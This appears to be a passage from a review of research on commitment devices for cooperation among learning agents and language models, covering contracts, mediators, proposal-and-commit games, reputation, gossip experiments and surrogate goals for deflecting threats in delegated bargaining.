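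With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, separate promises fail more clearly. Row can promise Column slightly more than 1 for cooperating, and a very large payment if Row itself cooperates, which ensures that Row will defect. Column then earns slightly more than 1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and Row earns almost 4 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A contract that needs both signatures prevents this, because a player who changes its own terms also loses what the other had promised.

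### Learning what to pay

Christoffersen and colleagues studied games with many steps in which one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect if every agent accepts it. They proved that if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of transfers, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total reward.

The proposer can write a contract that makes any agent who departs from the best joint plan pay more than it could gain by departing. It can also charge the others for signing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row could charge Column a fee of 1. Column would then get 1, the same as without a contract, and Row would get 3, so the proposer takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair in many settings, and they show that the theorem can fail if more than one agent may propose contracts.

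A result about every equilibrium is much stronger than an existence result, but this one needs a further assumption about voting. If agents vote simultaneously and each expects another to reject the contract, none of them gains by accepting, so they could reject every contract and defect. Tewolde and colleagues likewise observe that defection by everyone remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under contracts.

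Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight reinforcement learners in five environments. In each environment, the agents could adjust only one number in the contract.

| Environment | The dilemma | What the number sets |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Defecting pays more than cooperating | What a defector pays the others |
| **Public goods** | Agents gain by investing less than the group needs | What an agent pays for each unit it does not invest |
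| **Harvest** | Apples regrow faster near other apples, but agents want to eat them now | The fine for eating an apple with few others nearby |
| **Cleanup** | Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river | The reward for removing a piece of waste |
| **Emergency Merge** | Cars hold up an ambulance behind them | What the ambulance pays cars for letting it pass |

They compared contracts with selfish learning, with "gifting", in which agents can give away reward at any time, and with a central controller that learned to choose all the agents' actions. Gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, because agents don't commit to their gifts beforehand.

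In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes, while selfish learners and gifting agents ended in poor equilibria. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning benefited much less from the contracts. To judge a contract, an agent has to know how everyone will behave under it, and no agent has learned this early in training.

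Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. For roughly the first nine-tenths, the agents played under contracts drawn at random and learned how to respond to each. They then froze this behaviour and trained the agents only to propose and accept contracts. This method, MOCA, did at least as well as the central controller in every version of the three more complex environments except Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for selfish learners to do best. MOCA could beat the controller without beating the theoretical optimum, because the controller has to search through combinations of actions whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents, and so can fall short of the optimum itself.

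The result for the eight-agent Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the measure of success was total reward, which barely distinguishes full cooperation from one agent cooperating while seven defect. Each agent earned 8 if all cooperated, but if only some did, the cooperators earned nothing and each defector earned 9. The total would therefore be 64 with full cooperation and 63 with one cooperator. Any permitted payment above 1 makes the outcome with one cooperator an equilibrium as well.

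The experimenters also supplied most of each solution. In Cleanup, an agent had to learn only how much to offer for cleaning, not that paying for it would help. Christoffersen and colleagues say they designed these contracts by hand and see learning what a contract should depend on as the next step.

### Two mediators with the same promise

When only some agents delegate, the usual mediator in the theory uses them to punish those that did not. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a milder mediator. Each agent submits an action and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator then looks for actions that give the delegating agents the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the submitted actions.

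If two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma both submit "defect" and delegate, the Pareto mediator makes them cooperate, because each then earns 2 instead of 1. If only one delegates, nothing changes. McAleer and colleagues proved that in two-player games, delegating to this mediator never lowers an agent's payoff. With more players, delegating can lower it, because an agent may do better by staying out while the others delegate.

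They compared the two mediators in a two-agent version of Cleanup, where each agent decided at the start of an episode whether to delegate for the rest of it. If both agents delegated, each mediator followed a cooperative policy trained in advance. If only one did, the Pareto mediator let both agents act for themselves, while the punishing mediator made the delegating agent follow a policy trained to minimise the other agent's reward.

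The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. When one agent tried delegating to the punishing mediator, the other usually did not delegate, and both earned little. Joint delegation earned the same reward under both mediators, so the failure came from learning rather than from the incentives at the cooperative equilibrium. Harsh punishment makes leaving a cooperative equilibrium less rewarding, but in this case it also kept the agents from reaching one.

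The same pattern appeared in games with random payoffs. The punishing mediator did as well as the Pareto mediator with two players and two actions, but fell further behind as the number of players or actions grew.

McAleer and colleagues also tested what happens when a mediator has inaccurate estimates of agents' preferences. In a game based on Yelp reviews, agents reserved tables at 300 restaurants, and the mediator had only a recommender system's predictions of how each agent would rate them. The Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a planner that assigned everyone a restaurant when these predictions were accurate, and much better than the planner when private tastes mattered more, because agents could decline to delegate to the mediator.

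### A mediator that learns

Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator alongside the agents. Their "naive" mediator learned to maximise the total reward of the agents that had delegated to it. This was enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a mediator, both agents cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. With one, they delegated about 96 per cent of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate almost always when both agents delegated and almost never when only one did.

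With three agents, free-riding becomes possible. In Ivanov and colleagues' public goods game, an agent that contributes loses 1 and gives each of the three agents, including itself, 2/3. If two agents delegate, the naive mediator contributes for both, and they earn 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 each. The third agent earns 4/3 without contributing, which is more than the 1 it would earn by delegating too. The theory therefore predicts that two agents will delegate and the third will not.

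A better mediator contributes for a pair only three-quarters of the time. The outsider then expects ¾ × 4/3 = 1, so it no longer gains by staying out. To find such strategies, Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints to the mediator's training. Agents that delegate should expect at least as much as they would get by staying out, and agents that stay out should expect no more than they would get by joining. Whenever the mediator violates a constraint, training gives that constraint more weight.

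The table shows average reward on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does.

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mediator** | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Naive mediator** | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| **Constrained mediator** | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the theory explains the naive mediator's failure, as its score is close to the 2/3 predicted when one agent free-rides. The theory also accounts for the remedy, as the constrained mediator learned to contribute for a pair of agents 77.4 per cent of the time, close to the ideal 75 per cent.

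Learning probably better explains the naive mediator's collapse with ten agents. Each contribution there returned only 0.2 to each agent, so at least six had to delegate before they gained from contributing. Agents delegated only 16 per cent of the time, so groups of six would seldom have formed by chance.

An agent can also stop delegating to a mediator that sacrifices its reward to raise the total. Ivanov and colleagues gave the second player in a Prisoner's Dilemma an extra action that earned the first player 5 and the second player nothing. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2, and mutual defection earned each 1. The naive mediator learned to sacrifice the second player, because this earned 5 in total while mutual cooperation earned 4, and the second player stopped delegating. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60 per cent of the time and the sacrifice about 40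 per cent. The second player's expected reward was then about 1.2, slightly more than from mutual defection, and it delegated 98 per cent of the time.

Longer commitments made the mediator more effective. In one two-round game, joint cooperation gave the first agent a payoff of −1 in the first round and 2 in the second, while mutual defection gave 0 in both. The first agent delegated to the mediator in the opening round 1 per cent of the time when agents decided separately for each round, and 99 per cent of the time when they had to commit to both rounds at once. In a ten-round public goods game with three agents, the constrained mediator scored 0.478 when agents could reconsider every round and 0.986 when they committed to all ten.

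### Proposing and accepting

Zhu and colleagues removed the mediator and let the agents negotiate. At each step of their Markov commitment game, every agent proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to them. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, each agent chooses an action independently.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one equilibrium is for both agents to propose cooperation, commit if the other has proposed it too, and defect if there is no agreement. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

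Each agent has to learn three policies, one for each stage. A proposal affects an agent's reward partly by changing whether the other agent commits. Suppose Column proposes cooperation, Row always commits, and both defect if there is no agreement. Let Column commit with probability a if Row proposes cooperation and with probability b if Row proposes defection. Row then expects

1 + a from proposing cooperation, and 1 + 2b from proposing defection.

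Row should propose cooperation if a is more than twice b. Column gains by raising a, because agreeing on mutual cooperation earns it 2 instead of 1, and by lowering b, because committing to cooperate while Row defects earns it 0. The two can therefore learn to cooperate, but if a and b start out equal, Row initially does better by proposing defection. If both agents stop proposing cooperation before they learn to reject bad offers, they can get stuck without cooperating.

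An ordinary learner discovers how its proposals affect the other agent's decisions only by trying many of them and averaging the rewards. Zhu and colleagues' method, differentiable commitment learning, includes this effect in the gradient. An agent uses the other's commitment policy, or an estimate of it learned from behaviour, to calculate how changing its own proposal would affect the chance of agreement. A yes-or-no decision has no useful derivative, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation during training. LOLA also uses the other agent's policy to calculate its gradient, but it predicts how the other will learn rather than how the other will respond to a proposal.

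Zhu and colleagues also tried penalizing proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement. This helps agents find acceptable deals, but it makes an agent's updates depend on other agents' rewards. The agents are therefore not purely selfish negotiators, although each can still refuse a deal.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and commit to cooperation, and to defect when there was no agreement. They did so even when they had to estimate each other's policies. They also learned to reject proposals in which the other agent would defect while they cooperated.

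In a second game, two agents moved along a line of four cells for 16 steps. Each step towards the other's starting point raised an agent's own reward by 1 and lowered the other's by 2, the same ratio as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to stay back, while agents trained with contracts, with mediators or independently did not.

A third game rewarded taking turns. If only one agent chose the selfish action, it earned 2 and the other lost 1. If both chose the same action, both earned nothing. No agreement about a single round benefits both agents, so Zhu and colleagues let their agents commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to alternate, earning an average of 0.5 each per round. Success depended on the length of the commitment, as it did with Ivanov and colleagues' mediator.

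The method also produced agreement in more than 99 per cent of cases in public goods games with two, three, five and ten agents. But the agents did not always cooperate fully, because requiring everyone's consent guarantees that each agent gains something, not that all of them contribute. The total reward was 1.99 with five agents and 3.66 with ten, compared with 2.5 and 5 if everyone had contributed. These totals are roughly what four contributors out of five and seven out of ten would produce. With four contributors out of five, each contributor gains 0.2 and the free-rider gains 1.2, so even a selfish contributor would accept the deal rather than have none.

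### Why the same contract method worked and failed

Zhu and colleagues also tested MOCA on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs Christoffersen and colleagues had used to illustrate contracts, but the agents ended in mutual defection. According to Zhu and colleagues, this happened because the agents could not find a mutually acceptable contract without a specific choice of contracts and hand-crafted rules.

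This result is consistent with the theorem. If a defector must pay more than 1, cooperation is dominant however the agents learn. Either the available contracts did not include a suitable payment, in which case the theorem does not apply, or they did and the agents failed to find it. Either way, much of the original success seems to have come from restricting the agents to a single, well-chosen number.

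The constrained mediator also did badly in Zhu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, where it settled on neither cooperation nor defection. The naive mediator came second to their own method. The theory does not explain the constrained mediator's failure, because when a mediator cooperates for both players in a two-player game, nobody is left outside to free-ride. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to inaccurate estimates of future reward and the changing weights on the constraints, both of which are learning problems.

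### Promises that nobody could break

The agents in these experiments delegated, or agreed to transfers or specific actions, on the condition that others did the same. None committed to a rule that responded to another agent's rule, as the devices in Kalai and colleagues' theorem do. Zhu and colleagues chose this design so that agents don't have to reveal their strategies and can't make incompatible promises. The experiments therefore didn't test whether learning agents can handle the full range of conditional commitments.

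The environments also enforced every promise perfectly. Contracts changed the agents' rewards directly, so agents could not break them, as Christoffersen and colleagues note. A mediator took over the actions of any agent that delegated to it, and Zhu and colleagues' environment carried out whatever the agents had agreed. Ivanov and colleagues explain that their mediator has to run centrally so that agents cannot pretend to delegate and then act for themselves. They mention cryptography as a possible alternative.

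Commitments may also become ineffective if other players cannot see them. Kalai and colleagues cite an argument by Katz and Shapiro that secretly instructing a delegate cannot change a game's equilibrium, though Fershtman and Kalai later argued that it can under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

An experimenter could easily add imperfect enforcement to these experiments by having the environment collect the payment t from a defector only with probability d. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a selfish agent should then cooperate if dt exceeds 1. A payment of 1.5 is enough if the environment collects it more than two-thirds of the time. Lowering d gradually would show whether trained agents stop cooperating at this threshold or well before it.

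## Mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation compared in language models

A language model can use any mechanism that a prompt describes, so Tewolde and colleagues could test repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same six models and the same four games. In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. In the experiments, the models achieved about 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation when they used contracts, but less than a third of it when they used reputation.

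### Equal on paper

The theorem from the start of this subject shows that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller of two kinds of reputation can each support full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium.

The proof adapts grim trigger to each case. With mediation, every player proposes a mediator that cooperates if everyone delegates to it and defects otherwise. They vote only for that mediator, and defect if the vote produces a different one. With contracts, they do the same with a contract that pays cooperators enough to make cooperation a dominant strategy.

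Under reputation, players meet a different partner each round and see a record of what that partner has done. In the simple version, the record covers only the partner's own past games. If a player defects to punish a cheat, their next partner sees the defection but cannot tell that it was justified. Tewolde and colleagues therefore prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that players would have no reason to carry out. The extended version also includes the records of past partners, and of their partners. Players can then treat everyone as good at first, mark as bad anyone who defects when all their partners are good, and defect only when they meet someone bad.

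Unlike in the theorem, the models saw only the last three rounds. For records cut off in this way, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium, even for repetition. The incentive to cooperate was still strong. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, a player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point. If the partner then defects for three rounds, the player loses on average 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points.

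### Proposals and votes

Three of the games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game and the three-player public goods game, with the payoffs given at the start of this subject. The fourth was the Traveler's Dilemma, also described there, but with four levels to choose from instead of eight. Undercutting therefore takes the players from 5 points each down to 2.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own total points and ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. Each repeated game lasted a fixed 15 rounds, and they weighted each round's payoff by the chance of reaching that round, so that random stopping times would not affect the scores.

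The models designed the mediators and contracts. A mediator was a list of the actions it would take for each possible number of delegating players. A contract set a payment for each action, which the player taking that action would receive from the other players or pay to them. Each model proposed one mediator or contract, then approved as many of the proposals as it liked. The software chose at random among the proposals with the most approvals. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

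Other researchers had been testing contracts with language-model agents since 2023, but Tewolde and colleagues believe they were the first to give such agents a mediator and to compare mechanisms.

### Defection without a mechanism

When the models played the games once with no mechanism, the five newer ones defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80 per cent of the time.

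Earlier studies had suggested that reasoning makes models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, running each 100 times. The table gives their cooperation rates.

| Developer | Model without reasoning | Model with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 16% |
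| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3% |
| **DeepSeek** | V3: 3% | R1: 0% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | the same, with extended thinking: 96% |

Making a single model reason had a similar effect. In a four-player public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 96 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Li and Shirado also formed groups of four that played for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, and GPT-4o's cooperation declined.

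*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the original experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4, and it gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, averaging 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 12.6 at its high one, although the high-setting figure comes from a single run.

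The difference had disappeared by the time of the comparison of mechanisms, in which Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected as consistently as the others. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. The instructions probably matter too, since neither of the earlier studies gave the models a goal. Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one here, multiplied by 100, yet GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time in theirs and only about half the time when told to maximise its own points.

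The newer models in Kundu and colleagues' similarity experiments also defected by default.

### How much each mechanism recovered

The table shows the average payoff in each game on a scale where 0 per cent is what players earn if all defect and 100 per cent is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
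| **None** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Extended reputation** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Simple reputation** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

The trust game figures are less informative than the others. When an investor invests and gets nothing back, the investor earns 0 and the recipient earns 20, which is the same average as when they cooperate and earn 10 each. The score therefore measures only how often investors invested, and exploiting an investor scores as highly as full cooperation. Without this game, the mechanisms rank in the same order, with contracts averaging 81 per cent, mediation 66, repetition 49, simple reputation 21 and extended reputation 16.

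Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms are within four points of each other. Mediation did worse in the public goods game largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often refused to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its dominant action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In a three-player game, a mediator that deters free-riding has to stop contributing when anyone stays out, so one player's refusal ends cooperation for all three. GPT-4o was also in 42 per cent of the three-player groups, compared with 31 per cent of the pairs.

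Contracts were easier to use. Once everyone had signed a good one, cooperating was each player's best action whatever the others did, and this was the easiest decision for the models. The group also needed only one good proposal, so not every model had to be good at designing contracts. In most settings, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

The models wrote better contracts for some games than for others. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of their contracts made contributing at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than keeping the point and sometimes better. In the trust game, 83 per cent of Claude's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium, but only 50 to 67 per cent of the other models' contracts did. The size of the payment needed may explain the difference. A recipient who keeps the money gains 10 points if the investor has invested,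 so the contract's payments have to favour sharing over keeping by at least 10 points. A difference of 1 point is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and half a point is enough in the public goods game.

Contracts could also be very unequal. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points and Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude would have earned 1 point if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average is very uncertain (±0.62), so a few one-sided contracts may account for much of the loss.

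Repetition demands more of each player, because the best move depends on how the partner will respond. The models handled this well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly in the public goods game, although the ratio of a defector's gain to its later loss is the same in both. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do best in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is simple or appears often in their training text.

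### What happens under selection

The averages above assume that all six models are equally common. In practice, people might switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with the replicator dynamics, starting each model at a share of one-sixth. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied a model's share by

e^(0.1 × the model's average payoff against the current population)

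and rescaled the shares to add up to 1.

With repetition, mediation or contracts, the final populations earned 99 to 100 per cent of the gain from cooperation. Without a mechanism, that share fell from 7 to 2 per cent.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why selection works in opposite directions. Without a mechanism, defection is the dominant strategy. GPT-4o still cooperated some of the time, so it died out, and the other models lost the extra payoff they had gained by exploiting it.

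Now suppose a mediator cooperates only if both players delegate, and let x be the share of the population that delegates. Delegators earn 2 when they meet each other and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + x. Players who stay out and defect earn 1. Delegators therefore spread from any starting share above zero.

Repetition requires a larger initial share of cooperators for cooperation to spread. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, and payoffs averaged per round, a grim trigger player earns 2 against its own kind and 0.8 against a defector. A defector earns 1.4 against grim trigger and 1 against another defector. If x is now the share of grim trigger players, they earn 0.8 + 1.2x and defectors earn 1 + 0.4x, so grim trigger spreads only if it starts with more than a quarter of the population. The six models cooperated in 77 per cent of their moves in this game, so the share of grim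 trigger players probably started well above a quarter. A population with more defectors at the start could have ended in full defection.

Early success did not always last. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest by the end. But none of the six agents had been trained to exploit the others, a test that Tewolde and colleagues leave for future work.

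The replicator dynamics could not be applied to reputation, because the method needs a payoff for each pair of models, and under reputation a model's payoff depends on all the models its partners have met. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether selection would have made reputation, the weakest mechanism, work better.

### Why reputation did badly

The models did worse with extended records, although in theory these should help by letting players tell punishment from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may not handle long histories well. They cite the finding by Liu and colleagues that cooperation between fixed partners often declined as the models saw more past rounds. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result in people, a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which very long memories led to grudges.

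However, most of the difference between the two kinds of reputation comes from the trust game, where the score is least informative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the number of visible rounds and the chance of another round, and found the following rates of cooperation.

| Visible rounds | Chance of another round | Simple reputation | Extended reputation | Repetition |
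|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 80% | 49% | 54% | 85% |
| **3** | 70% | 54% | 47% | 86% |
| **3** | 80% | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| **3** | 90% | 32% | 41% | 84% |
| **4** | 80% | 42% | 41% | 85% |

Extended records did better than simple ones in two of the five settings, so the evidence that they do harm is weak, though there is stronger evidence that they don't help. Repetition scored 77 per cent in the main setting and 84 to 86 per cent in the others, with no clear pattern, so differences of several points in this table may be noise.

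Under simple reputation, cooperation fell from 54 to 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, which is too large a drop to dismiss in this way. A selfish player should cooperate more when the game is likely to continue, because a good reputation is then worth more. Models in other studies of repeated games also responded weakly or oddly to the chance of another round.

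Part of this anomaly may come from the scoring. Each round is weighted by the chance of reaching it, so the first three rounds make up about two-thirds of the score when the chance of another round is 70 per cent, but only about 30 per cent when it is 90. The models were more willing to cooperate with a partner who had no record than with one who had cooperated in the previous round. If cooperation fades as records build up, the score will fall as later rounds gain weight, even if the models ignore the chance of another round. Comparing the same round across the three settings would distinguish this weighting effect from a response by the models to that chance.

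Under reputation, the models' written reasoning often mentioned uncertainty about the other players (58 per cent of cases) but not reciprocity. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. When partners keep changing, this spreads defection, because a player that defects against a defector gives its next partner a reason to defect.

Yet the same models used reputation very well in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by cheating. They averaged 4.96 out of 5 points with simple reputation and 4.89 with extended reputation, compared with 3.67 with no mechanism. Contracts scored lowest of the mechanisms, at 4.33. The models could therefore understand the reputation records well enough to use them, and their difficulties arose when a partner might gain by defecting.

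### Reputation in other experiments

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) found that reputation supported cooperation in one of three models. Twelve copies of a model played a game in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. No pair met twice, but donors could see how recipients had behaved before. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed strategies that rewarded givers and punished free-riders, partly by considering how a recipient's own past partners had behaved. GPT-4o agents became steadily less trusting, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved little. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

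Gossip has produced the most encouraging results. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a donor can give up c to provide a recipient with b. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, with a new partner. If others refuse to help anyone known to have refused, a donor who gives loses c now and gains b in the next round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium if γb is at least c, where γ is the discount factor. If only the two players involved know what happened, a refusal has no later consequences and the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for everyone to refuse.

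Zhu and colleagues let each recipient send a public message about the donor in one of five tones of varying severity. Gossip increased cooperation across eight language models, and the agents identified and shunned persistent defectors. Messages that only labelled a donor good or bad could not fully replace gossip. Reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than chat models did. They gave when their reputation made it worthwhile and refused when they could expect no return, while some chat models gave in both cases. That sensitivity to incentives fits the earlier findings on free-riding better than the idea that reasoning makes models selfish in general, because a selfish player should free-ride in Li and Shirado's one-shot games.

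Reputation did much better in the gossip study than in the comparison of mechanisms, perhaps because a gossiping witness passes on a judgement, whereas the models in the comparison received a nested list of moves and had to judge each partner themselves. The prompts for gossiping agents could also include an explanation of the equilibrium, which gives them part of the answer. Tewolde and colleagues leave open a version of their experiment in which the system labels actions as good or bad, which would be a good test of the first explanation.

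### Enforcement and richer settings

The ranking partly reflects the perfect enforcement that the experimenters gave contracts and mediators, as in the reinforcement-learning experiments. Repetition and reputation were given no enforcement and did not need it. If enforcement sometimes failed, contracts might lose much of their lead.

Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three repeats are enough for averages over dozens of model combinations but too few for conclusions about any one combination. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o and Qwen account for much of the failure to delegate, so mediation could well match contracts in a population of newer models, as it did under selection.

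The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, put language-model agents in situations where they had to reach agreements by talking, a process that textbook games mostly leave out. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios in which workers decided whether to strike, villages threatened by raiders negotiated an alliance, and merchants haggled over prices. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which then faced scenarios and partners they had not seen before.

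The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small, older model, and several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so the average is a poor guide to what current models can do. But the comparison of mechanisms hardly tested the skills that these agents lacked. In that comparison, a model could propose a contract by filling in a number for each action, and the other players could only approve it, sign it or refuse.

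## Surrogate goals that deflect threats against delegated agents

An agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat. Contracts and mediators help players who all want to reach a better outcome, but they do not stop one player from making a demand and hurting another who refuses. A principal can limit the damage by giving its agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal added so that others threaten it instead of something the principal cares about.

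Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

### Threatening to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice, a rival, announces that she will spend $100 on negative ads about the business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice may carry out the threat, which wastes her money and hurts Bob.

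Suppose Bob has told his agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on such ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and she burns it.

Some invented numbers show why Bob doesn't need to predict what will happen. Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and the ads would cost Bob $500. Let g be the probability that the agent gives in, and c the probability that Alice carries out her threat after a refusal. With either threat, Alice expects to gain

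200g − 100(1 − g)c.

Bob expects to lose 200g + 500(1 − g)c if Alice threatens to run ads, but only 200g if she threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal reduces his expected loss by 500(1 − g)c, which is never negative, and leaves Alice no worse off.

Bob still loses $200 whenever his agent gives in. Baumann acknowledges in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that surrogate goals do not prevent extortion, and suggests combining them with other defences.

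### Improvements that need no forecast

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), turned the idea into a general theory. Suppose that by default the principals tell their agents to play a game Γ as well as they can. The principals could instead tell them to play a different game, Γˢ, with fewer actions or different payoffs. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if, with certainty,

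uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every principal i,

where Π is the outcome the agents reach in a game and uᵢ is what that outcome is really worth to principal i.

An ordinary agreement requires some forecast of Π. In chicken, for example, two drivers could toss a coin to decide who goes straight. With the payoffs of 1.5 and 0.5 used earlier, each would get 1 on average. A driver confident that the other will swerve expects 1.5 and refuses the coin toss. If both are this confident, no such agreement appeals to both, even though they are about to crash.

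Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate their solution with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Having an army is always better than not having one, so both commissions will raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war.

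The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before. Where they would have gone to war, they now make incompatible demands without armies, which harms nobody. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the matching one, since otherwise either could gain by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that agents never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing these actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions correspond one to one and each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of those in the other, plus a constant.

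*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a version of chicken in which readers can check this numerically. Column has a third action, conceding, which always gives Row 8 and Column 0. Swerving is always better for Column, so it never concedes. The table shows the payoffs from the other actions before and after the improvement.

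| | Column dares | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

To get the new payoffs, the players first commit to an outcome for each pair of words, then each writes down "dare" or "swerve" instead of doing it. If both write "swerve", Column concedes and Row gives Column 4 of its 8 points. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

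Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player ranks all options as before. For example, both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6. Whatever the players do, neither gets less than they would for the same actions in the original game.

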